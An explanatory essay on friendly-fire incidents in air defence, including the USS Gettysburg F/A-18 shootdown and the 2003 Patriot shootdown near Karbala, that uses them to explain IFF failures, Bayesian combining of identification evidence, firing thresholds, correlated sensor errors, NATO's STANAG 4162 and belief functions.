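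The software can match a radar track to an aircraft's reported position only if the report is recent. An aircraft flying at 300 knots travels 1.9 km in 12 seconds and 9.3 km in a minute. If the link drops out for a minute and the software leaves the last report on the screen, the friendly symbol stays where the aircraft was, while the aircraft's radar track, 9 km away, has no label. If the software deletes old reports instead, the aircraft loses its friendly symbol. Misaligned sensors can also put the symbol and the track in different places, even when the report is new.

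In procedural identification, an aircraft shows that it is friendly by following an agreed procedure, such as a flight plan or return corridor, and does not need to send a radio reply. Suppose planners tell returning pilots to enter a corridor 80 km from their carrier between 22:00 and 22:30, fly at 1,500 to 2,000 metres and stay below 180 metres per second. At 154 metres per second, a pilot takes almost nine minutes to fly the corridor, which gives the ships plenty of time to check the track against the plan.

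The method fails when people work from different plans or an aircraft cannot keep to its own. A damaged aircraft may take a shortcut, a tanker may stay out longer than expected, and a flight may be late, as Iran Air Flight 655 was. An enemy who has watched earlier returns can also send a missile down the corridor. Planners can change the route often to prevent this, but every change makes it more likely that some ship or battery still has the old route.

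Recognition by sight is the most direct method, but it usually comes too late. At 10 km, the human eye can separate points about 3 metres apart. It can therefore distinguish only about six points along an 18-metre fighter seen from the side, enough to show that something is there but rarely what it is. At 3 km it can distinguish about 20, which makes the fighter much easier to recognise, but an aircraft closing at 250 metres per second will arrive in 12 seconds. The fighter looks even smaller head-on, and at night an observer may see only its lights.

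Cameras and radar signatures work at longer range, but they mostly reveal an aircraft's type, which may not settle whose it is. Pilots with their own sensors also make mistakes. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

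### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, was responsible for air and missile defence in the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to protect shipping from missile and drone attacks by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser followed on 18 December, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), an account of the Navy's investigation.

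The cruiser's crew had little practice working with the carrier's aircraft. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that the units never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

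**Faults in the equipment**

Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that connected the Gettysburg to other units, Business Insider reported. The problems affected tracking, identification and the coordination of weapons. Link 16 also worsened noticeably in the weeks before the shootdown and dropped out repeatedly in the last days and hours.

The IFF equipment failed in several ways. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list:

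- **Stale returns.** The display showed old IFF information, which may no longer have matched the aircraft's position.
- **Missing Mode 5 returns.** The encrypted replies did not appear on the display.
- **Uncorrelated returns.** The IFF information did not match up with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.
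- **Spiral tracks.** IFF tracks appeared on the display as spirals.

These faults are particularly deceptive because the equipment still seems to work. A dead display would warn the crew, but when a display shows only some replies, the crew can mistake a missing one for evidence that the aircraft did not answer. If the system fails to match a reply to its track, the operator may also see an unlabelled track even though the aircraft answered correctly.

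The watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer. In the last five hours, the crew had to reset the IFF system five times, roughly twice the week's average rate if resets and failures were counted in the same way. Nobody reported these failures to the strike group, although its standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF.

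**A plan the cruiser did not know**

On the evening of 21 December, the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team attending the rehearsal meeting. Shukla writes that the Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. These did not cover the plan for the defending fighters, the zones that fighters and ships' missiles would share, or the ranges at which one would hand a target to the other.

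The chain of command made this gap more serious. An officer on the Truman controlled the fighters, and the Gettysburg controlled the missiles. Both worked under "command by negation", which lets subordinates act on their own initiative unless a superior overrules them. That saves time during a missile attack, but it depends on the superior knowing what subordinates are about to do and noticing when they are wrong.

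The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than the crew had expected. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, three hours behind local time, and come mostly from Shukla's chronology.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16; the outage lasts until just after 21:00 |
| 18:21 | An E-2D, the carrier's radar aircraft, reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
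| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats, and some of the returning jets join the defence |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands; defending fighters, tankers and the E-2D remain in the air |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | The Gettysburg announces that it is engaging one of them and fires |
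| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires at the other |

The change that sent strike aircraft to join the defence surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern. Some messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned. Seck reports that by the time the last jets approached, observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. This belief made procedural identification misleading, because a crew that expects no more friendly aircraft has only hostile explanations for two tracks heading towards the carrier, even if they could be returning tankers.

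**The shots**

Shortly before the jets arrived, the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and it restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The E-2D overhead was also having trouble with its radar, and a new watch was taking over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew runs the ship's sensors and weapons. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the team concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

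The leading jet, a two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet configured as a tanker, had already contacted the carrier's approach controllers. It was descending through 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 300 knots (154 metres per second), too high and too slow for a typical cruise missile. The trailing jet was 5 nautical miles behind and passing 5,000 feet. But the reduced radar coverage may have given the crew only a short history of each track, and only about a minute passed between detection and the first launch.

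The tanker's pilot and weapon systems officer saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone they had been looking for. It turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers recovered both.

The crew of the trailing jet saw the explosion and then a second launch. The pilot accelerated with the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet (30 metres). The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The ship's own helicopter was close by during both launches, and nobody had warned the helicopter's crew.

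**Calls that nobody acted on**

At about 23:25, the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the watch had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly aircraft, but the battle watch captain, who oversaw the group's operations, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigation found that people had ignored or not heard other calls to stop, according to TWZ.

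Only 40 seconds separated the launches, so an order to save the trailing jet would have had to come almost immediately. An order several minutes later would still have been worth giving because the third aircraft was in danger too. The friendly symbols also show that at least part of the group's identification equipment was working. Someone in the strike group could see that the label was wrong, but the correction did not reach the people firing in time.

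**The finding on the captain's decision**

Investigators called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that he could have understood and dealt with the faulty equipment and weak training beforehand.

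This finding is harsher than a judgement on the final minute alone, because it faults Hodges for acting on beliefs that information aboard the ship and in the group contradicted. He believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, that IFF was working and that two silent objects were heading for the carrier, which gave him an apparently good reason to fire. The investigators traced the error to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with fewer options.

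Others shared the blame. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that watch crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the trailing jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and training.

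The accounts differ on how much to blame the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. It lists no equipment fault. The Aviationist even writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own account includes the IFF malfunction. That claim is hard to reconcile with the problems the investigation describes with the ship's IFF and Link 16, or with the Navy's later discovery that the IFF software fault affected other ships.

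Reliable equipment would probably have prevented the shots, since two Mode 5 replies on the right tracks would have contradicted the missile label. But the crew could also have prevented the shots with the faulty equipment if they had known about the faults. Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised crew members for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew showed automation bias by treating the absence of a friendly reply as information from a working system.

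### Drones with nothing to say who owns them

Small drones often carry no military transponder, so the main safeguard is procedural identification, which requires operators to tell other forces when and where they will fly. This safeguard failed near Fort Hancock, Texas, on 26 February 2026, when a laser was fired at a drone whose operator, the border agency CBP, had not given that notice.

The military, the Federal Aviation Administration and CBP described the target in a joint statement as a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace (Funk and Toropin, *Our heads are exploding*, 2026). Members of Congress revealed who owned the drone and accused the administration of bypassing a bill to train drone operators and improve communication between the agencies.

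On the Gettysburg, the sources meant to identify aircraft existed, but their information did not reach the watch team in usable form. At Fort Hancock, the military had no flight notice to look up. A shared flight schedule or a position broadcast from the drone would have helped, but hostile operators can imitate an unencrypted broadcast, so the military would still need to check it against the schedule.

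The opposite error occurred during an attack on Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. An enemy drone struck the living quarters, killing three soldiers (William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett) and wounding more than 70 people.

The next day, two officials said that the base might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time, and that as a result nobody had tried to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). A later assessment, reported by the Washington Post and quoted by UAS Vision, suggested instead that the drone had flown too low for the radar to detect.

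The Army's full inquiry supported neither explanation in its simple form. Stars and Stripes (2025) published a detailed account based on the inquiry's report of more than 4,500 pages, much of which the Army withheld. At 05:30 the watch team was following an American drone finishing a flight. About a minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar, approaching from the south. The team kept its attention and its powerful camera on the friendly drone as it came in to land. The attacker hit the base at 05:35.

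The inquiry blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Nobody had misidentified the track as friendly. The friendly drone mattered mainly because it distracted the team, and the attackers may have timed the strike for that moment. In NATO's categories, the track was effectively still pending when the aircraft reached the base.

Members of the watch said they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. It is unclear whether one of those was the drone. If it was, the team misclassified the type of object after all. The radars could not classify objects as drones, and the crew was tired after long night shifts. Investigators also found confusion about who could make decisions.

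Even with a correct label, the base could not have shot the drone down. It had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or disrupting their flight, and higher command had refused its request for a stronger system. But the watch had about four minutes to order everyone to take cover. A warning had arrived some 90 minutes earlier that militias were discussing an attack, so the watch should have sounded an alarm for an unexplained track without waiting for proof of whose it was.

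### Showing the age and condition of each source

The Gettysburg's screens labeled the two jets "unknown." That label did not distinguish an aircraft that had failed to answer a working interrogator from one that the ship could not question properly. A more useful display would show the latest result from each source, the age of that result, and the condition of the equipment. The invented example below uses a situation similar to the cruiser's.

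| Source | Result for this track | Age | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | No reply to six questions | 4 seconds | Five resets in five hours; no reply from a known friend for 12 minutes |
| Link 16 | No position report nearby | 90 seconds | Link interrupted |
| Flight plan | No aircraft expected | 3 hours | Not updated since the commander reassigned several jets |
| Radar | 154 metres per second, descending through 610 metres | 2 seconds | Full coverage restored 3 minutes ago |

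The last two columns of the table show that the three apparent reasons to suspect the track are mainly reasons to distrust the equipment and the plan. The radar figures are the only recent evidence from a source that was working properly, and they do not fit a cruise missile well.

The software can test the IFF system by interrogating aircraft the crew has already identified. On the night of the shootdown, the E-2D and the ship's helicopter were both available. If such an aircraft normally replies to 95% of interrogations, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so three consecutive misses should trigger a warning beside every unidentified track. The test would also have to check that the reply appeared on the screen and on the correct track to catch the Gettysburg's other faults. A test of the receiver alone could pass while operators saw no reply.

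If the software removes a friend label as soon as one reply is missing, a brief interruption will cause it to mark every friendly aircraft as unknown. If it keeps the label indefinitely, the label may end up on an enemy aircraft after two tracks cross. Instead of doing either, the software could show "friend, last confirmed 40 seconds ago" so the crew can see how old the evidence is. To avoid filling the screen, it could show full details only for the selected track and highlight sources that are old or faulty.

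A watch change needs a proper handover even when the displays are good. The outgoing watch should name each fault, when it last occurred and what it prevents the crew from seeing. The list should include recent resets even if the equipment is working at the time, because a reset that has to be repeated every hour has not fixed the fault. The new watch can then question a known friend itself before it takes over. It also needs a count of aircraft still in the air. If the carrier has launched 30 aircraft and recovered 24, six are still due, and two unidentified tracks descending towards the carrier could easily be among them.

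The crew should also report faults to the rest of the force. If the Truman's staff had known that the cruiser's IFF was failing every hour, they could have sent the cruiser identities from the carrier's own equipment or required another ship to confirm them. Command by negation is much riskier when the superior does not know which of a subordinate's sensors are unreliable.

An aircraft's silence is much stronger evidence that it is hostile when the ship's interrogator is known to be working. For example, if hostile aircraft never answer and 2% of friendly aircraft stay silent when the interrogator is working, silence is 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If the interrogator is out of order 30% of the time and nobody knows when, friendly aircraft are silent in 30% of cases because of the ship's fault, plus 2% of the remaining 70%, for a total of 31.4%. Silence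 is then only about three times as likely from a hostile aircraft.

When the interrogator fails, the crew can learn nothing from a track's silence, because friendly and enemy aircraft look the same. A display that reliably shows when the interrogator is working restores the factor of 50 for the 70% of the time when the interrogator works. Even then, a silent track may well be friendly if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber hostile ones in the area.

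## Combining the evidence and setting the point at which to fire

Suppose the interrogator is working, so that silence is 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one, but 1,000 friendly aircraft are flying for every hostile one. The crew will find 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 silent friendly aircraft for each silent hostile one, so a silent aircraft has a 1 in 21 chance of being hostile. To decide whether to fire, the crew needs this probability and a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

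### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let T mean that an object is a threat, N that it is not, and E a piece of evidence, such as a missile label from a battery's computer. P(E | T) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the object is a threat. The probability that T and E are both true equals P(E | T) × P(T), and it also equals P(T | E) × P(E). Therefore

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) ÷ P(E).

The same formula holds with N in place of T. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

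P(T | E) ÷ P(N | E) = [P(T) ÷ P(N)] × [P(E | T) ÷ P(E | N)].

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the evidence. The right side is the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, which come from the base rate. For the silent aircraft, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 50 give posterior odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of 1 in 21.

Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which has to account for the evidence already counted. If two sensors make their errors independently, each keeps the ratio it would have alone. But a label that one sensor relays from the other has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

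### The firing threshold

Let F be the cost of a false engagement, M the cost of a missed threat, and p the probability that the object is a threat. If a shot always destroys its target, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a threat is three times as bad as firing at a harmless object, the threshold is 25%, and if it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. A crew defending a crowded base against a missile that may carry chemicals can therefore have good reason to fire at an object that is probably harmless.

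Interceptors sometimes miss, and each one fired is unavailable for the next attack. If an interceptor hits with probability k and the loss from using it is c, the threshold becomes (F + c/k) ÷ (F + M). With F = 100, M = 300, c = 5 and k = 0.8, the threshold rises only from 25% to 26.6%. The judgement about F and M matters far more. Commanders have to make that judgement beforehand and express it in the rules of engagement, because a crew cannot weigh an airliner full of passengers against a barracks in the last minute.

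### What waiting gains and costs

The threshold compares firing now with never firing. Usually the crew can also wait for another measurement, at the price of a later shot.

Suppose a track has a 40% chance of being a missile, F is 100 and M is 300. Firing now leaves time for a second interceptor, and the pair stops a missile 96% of the time. If firing at an aircraft always destroys it, the expected loss from firing now is 0.6 × 100 for the aircraft plus 0.4 × 0.04 × 300 for missiles that get through, or 64.8.

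Alternatively, the crew can wait 15 seconds to see whether the object falls along a missile's arc. A real missile passes this test 90% of the time and an aircraft 5% of the time. The crew then fires only at objects that pass, with one interceptor that hits 80% of the time. The expected cost has three parts:

- 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3 for aircraft that pass the test
- 0.4 × 0.1 × 300 = 12 for missiles that fail it
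- 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 300 = 21.6 for missiles that pass but escape the interceptor

The total is 36.6, so waiting is better, although the 40% probability was well above the 25% threshold. Waiting remains better as long as the later shot has at least a 54% chance of hitting. If waiting leaves no time to fire, every missile gets through, for an expected loss of 120, and the crew should fire now.

The RAF board found that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado, which suggests that waiting would have been valuable in that case. Crews facing Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets had much less time to wait. They had to detect and engage the rockets within about 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which summarises the history written by the Army command in charge of missile defence. That command recommended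 considering more senior officers for Patriot batteries to improve such quick decisions.

### The base rate in Iraq

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties (individual flights) and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign. The Board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, but its figures give about 4,600 to 1. The table shows how many sorties the Patriot system would have labelled as missiles at three illustrative error rates, assuming it labelled all nine missiles correctly.

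| Sorties mislabelled as missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

Even if a system had classified 99.9% of aircraft correctly in Iraq, more than four-fifths of its missile alarms would have been false. With one error per 10,000 aircraft, about 4 of 13 alarms would have been false.

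The calculation treats each sortie as one opportunity for error, but many sorties never passed a Patriot radar. If only half did, the number of false alarms would halve. Other flights passed several radars, some of them repeatedly. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in 10,000 per observation would have produced hundreds of false alarms, so it matters whether a manufacturer's error rate is per observation or per flight.

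The Arms Control Association reports that the Army command counted at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine. Four of the others were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not officially explain why Patriot left the remaining nine unengaged, though it implied that at least three were heading where they would do no harm. If Patriot failed to recognise some of them, its likelihood ratio was lower than the value assumed in the table. The share of false alarms would stay the same, because it depends only on the alarms that sounded.

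The real number of false alarms is not public. Patriot fired at two friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles, but crews also saw false tracks that they did not fire at. According to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery, said the operators saw "spurious targets" labelled as ballistic missiles. Some did not correspond to any real object, and others were American aircraft.

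Crews could not easily learn how common such errors were. According to the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper on lessons from the war, Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about the anomalies they experienced. A crew that had seen one false missile might have thought it was a local fault.

An average over the whole campaign can also mislead a crew at a particular moment. If another sensor has just detected a launch towards the battery, there may be one missile for every five aircraft on the screen. A single report with a likelihood ratio of 100 then raises the odds that the track is a missile to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. The lack of a launch warning should lower the odds, but only if warnings arrive reliably. The same Army paper lists a failure to receive launch warnings over Link 16.

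No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. With the prior odds that an aircraft was hostile so close to zero, its failure to answer an IFF question was hardly any reason to think it hostile. But a crew can apply this reasoning only if it knows the object is an aircraft, and the Patriot crews thought they were looking at missiles. Coyle said that if they could not tell the two apart, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

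Whether stricter rules would have been right depends on F and M. At the 25% threshold, a crew should hold fire if 18% of alarms are real and fire if 69% are. At the 5% threshold, it should fire in both cases, even though in the 18% case it would shoot at 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. Few commanders would accept that, which suggests that they either put F higher than they might admit or would look for more evidence first.

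### Reports that repeat each other

A second sensor is the obvious source of more evidence. Suppose a Patriot radar labels every missile correctly and mislabels 1% of aircraft as missiles, a likelihood ratio of 100. Starting from odds of 9 missiles to 41,000 aircraft sorties, a single report gives a 2.1% probability that the target is a missile, because 410 sorties would receive the same label. If a second radar makes its errors independently, only 4.1 sorties receive the label from both, so the likelihood ratios multiply to 10,000 and the probability rises to 69%. If the second report merely repeats the first, all 410 sorties receive both labels and the probability stays at 2.1%.

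Most pairs of sensors fall between these extremes. How much the second radar helps depends on how often it mislabels an aircraft that the first has already mislabelled.

| Share of the first radar's errors that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 69% |
| 10% | 10 | 18% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 100% (a copy) | 1 | 2% |

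Even a modest overlap between the two radars' errors removes most of the benefit of combining them. Testing each radar separately cannot reveal the overlap, because each has an error rate of 1% in every row. Testers have to test both radars on the same aircraft and count the errors they share.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18C after several crews had agreed that it was a missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had worried about this danger. In an e-mail quoted by UPI (2003), he described "airborne highways" that kept aircraft apart and away from Patriot batteries. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq each day.

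The Army had moved Patriot batteries north into central Iraq to protect advancing troops against a feared chemical attack. One battalion was in the Karbala Gap, southwest of Baghdad. White and another pilot flew into its coverage while returning south to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives the fullest public account of the tracks. An E-3, the Air Force's radar aircraft, was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns, and nobody had matched its tracks to the E-3's. The system then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending.

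According to US Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery then identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the command post to which it reported. The command post designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, also detected the jet, took it for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and nearby troops. The crews became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command post ordered the launch of two interceptors.

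White radioed that two missiles were tracking him and turned hard, but one hit his aircraft within five or six seconds, according to SOFREP, a military news site that gives no source for these details. Searchers found his body ten days later.

CNA gives a different account of the last step, in which an operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. Central Command may have treated that order as the order to launch, but neither account makes this clear. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story, reports that the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though Central Command's summary gave no details.

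**How much evidence the crews had**

Three groups agreed that the jet was a missile. If each had been an independent source with a likelihood ratio of 100, their confidence would have been reasonable, because the probability of a missile would have been 99.5%, even starting from odds of 9 to 41,000.

However, the command post was not an independent source. A Patriot battalion's coordination centre has no radar of its own and works from what its batteries and data links send it. When it designated the track a missile, it was mostly passing on the first battery's judgement, so its agreement should have been given a likelihood ratio close to 1.

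The battery near the front had its own radar, so random noise would have affected its measurements separately. But both batteries used Patriot equipment with the same kind of classification rules, and both observed the same jet on the same path. If that path met the criteria for a missile at one battery, it could easily meet them at the other. Central Command has not disclosed whether the second crew knew of the missile designation when it made its own assessment. If the crew did know, its judgement was even less independent.

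No public source gives the figures needed to calculate how often the two batteries would make the same error. If the second battery would repeat half of the first one's errors, the probability of a missile was about 4% instead of 99.5%. The probability at Karbala may have been higher, because a ballistic missile attack was more likely near the front than across the whole theatre.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that interference between radars could have caused both batteries to make the same mistake. When two similar radars illuminate one aircraft, each may receive echoes of the other's pulses. If such an echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds late, the radar places a false object 15 km beyond the aircraft (300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2). For a jet 30 km away at a height of 9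 km, the false object would appear on the same line of sight, 45 km away at a height of about 13.5 km. As the jet moves, the delay changes, and Postol calculated that for some positions the false object would descend at about the speed of a short-range ballistic missile.

Postol's explanation fits Riggs's account of missiles that did not exist. According to the Arms Control Association, the Army command also wrote that electronic interference on the crowded battlefield could have contributed to the loss of a US fighter. But Postol had to estimate where the batteries were, and his theory does not easily explain the hit, because an interceptor aimed at a ghost 15 km beyond the jet would normally miss the jet. CNA's account, in which the system misclassified the jet's own track, avoids this problem, but neither it nor Central Command's summary explains what caused the error.

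**The report that could have helped**

The E-3 was a much better source of independent evidence because it had a different radar and crew and observed from another direction. If its friendly label was 100 times as probable for a friendly aircraft as for a missile, adding that label to two fully independent Patriot reports would have cut the probability of a missile from 69% to 2%. The label was available, but because the tracks remained separate, the Patriot crews did not apply it to the object they were about to shoot at.

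The Defense Science Board found this to be a general weakness. Its members wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield, and that the links and software for matching tracks between different systems were "simply not there". CNA adds that planners had not set up return corridors, which could have given another independent sign that an aircraft was friendly. The "airborne highways" in White's e-mail evidently did not give the Patriot crews that sign.

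Central Command released its summary more than 20 months after the shootdown and disciplined nobody. White's father, Dennis, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. By then the Army had given battalion command posts satellite radios linking them to higher headquarters and had changed the software to classify and match tracks better, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

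### NATO's method for combining identity evidence

NATO has a standard procedure for this calculation, STANAG 4162. Stroscher and Schneider helped develop the standard and built a prototype for a German air-defence centre, then described a draft of the standard in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000).

The software first converts each source's output into a list of likelihoods, one for each kind of object the source can distinguish. A missed IFF reply, for example, might have a probability of 2% if the aircraft is friendly and 100% if it is hostile. The software multiplies the lists from all the sources and then applies the base rates once, to obtain the probability that the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Finally, it uses a table of the loss from each decision for each kind of object to recommend the decision with the lowest expected loss.

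The loss table extends the firing threshold to more than two choices. In this invented example, the crew can also hold fire and investigate.

| Decision | Loss if it is a missile | Loss if it is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | 100 |
| Investigate | 60 | 5 |
| Dismiss the track | 300 | 0 |

If the probability of a missile is p, firing has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), investigating 60p + 5(1 − p), and dismissing the track 300p. Dismissing has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 2%, investigating when p is between 2% and 61%, and firing when p is above 61%. Two independent Patriot reports put the probability at 69%, which would lead to a recommendation to fire. If the second report only repeats the first, the two count as one and the probability is 2.1%, just high enough to investigate. Commanders can prepare different tables of losses for peacetime and war.

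Under the standard, units exchange likelihoods before anyone applies a base rate, so that the base rate is counted only once. If two batteries each started with odds of 9 to 41,000 that a track was a missile, multiplied them by a likelihood ratio of 100 and sent the resulting odds to a command post, multiplying the two results would count the rarity of missiles twice. The command post would calculate the probability of a missile as about 1 in 2,000 instead of 69%.

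Units that exchange likelihoods can still make the opposite error of counting the same evidence twice. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the sources are independent given the object's type and identity. A later edition of NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009, since replaced) includes a chapter on combining sources that depend on each other. To use any of the methods in it, the software has to know where each report came from. A command post that relays a battery's label should therefore include the battery's name, so that another unit does not mistake the relay for a new observation.

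Stroscher and Schneider tested how much inaccurate base rates and likelihoods affected the results. They found no problem when the sensors were well understood and at least some contributed useful evidence. Contradictory sources caused more trouble, but the software could detect these cases and alert the operator. These findings are reassuring for ordinary air traffic, where several good sources usually agree, but less so when one kind of object is extremely rare. If missiles had been ten times rarer than in the Iraq example, two independent reports would have given a missile probability of 18% instead of 69%. If missiles had been ten times more common, the probability would have been 96%.

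### Belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory is a way to combine evidence without a base rate. Each source distributes a total weight of 1 among the possible answers, and it can give some of that weight to "missile or aircraft" for evidence that does not distinguish between the two. The belief in "missile" is the weight given to that answer alone, and is the lower end of a range. The upper end is its plausibility, which also includes the weight given to "missile or aircraft".

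To combine two sources, the software multiplies each weight from one by each weight from the other and assigns each product to the answer both allow. The product for "missile" and "missile or aircraft" goes to "missile". "Missile" and "aircraft" contradict each other, so the software discards their product and scales up the remaining products to total 1.

A likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a missile corresponds to a weight of 0.99 on "missile" and 0.01 on "missile or aircraft". Combining two such reports leaves 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on "missile or aircraft". The table compares the results with those from Bayes' rule, assuming that all the reports are independent and that the E-3's friendly label puts a weight of 0.99 on "aircraft".

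| Evidence | Bayes' rule with odds of 9 to 41,000 | Belief in "missile" without a base rate |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot report | 2% | 99% |
| Two Patriot reports | 69% | 99.99% |
| Two Patriot reports and the E-3's friendly label | 2% | 99% |

The large gap comes entirely from the base rate. If the software treats the base rate as one more source, with a weight of 9/41,009 on "missile" and the rest on "aircraft", both methods give the same answers. Leaving out such a lopsided base rate is a serious mistake, whatever the merits of the theory. Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, so a repeated report inflates belief, as it does in a Bayesian calculation that treats the repeat as new evidence.

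The case for the theory is stronger when nobody can justify a base rate, as in the first hours of a war or when a radar starts to show objects it used to filter out. A Bayesian with no evidence might assume even odds and report 50%, which is also the result of combining two strong reports that contradict each other. Belief functions distinguish these situations. With no evidence, they put all the weight on "missile or aircraft". With the two contradictory reports, they leave almost no weight there, and the software discards 98% of the combined weight as contradictory. Showing the crew that figure could help, since it suggests that a sensor is faulty or that two tracks belong to different objects.

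Belief functions also suit a source that can only narrow the choice. A radar that recognises an engine used by both the Boeing 757 and the C-17 can assign its weight to "757 or C-17" without dividing it between them. Bayes' rule can represent the same evidence by giving both aircraft equal likelihoods, but it needs a base rate to produce a probability for each.

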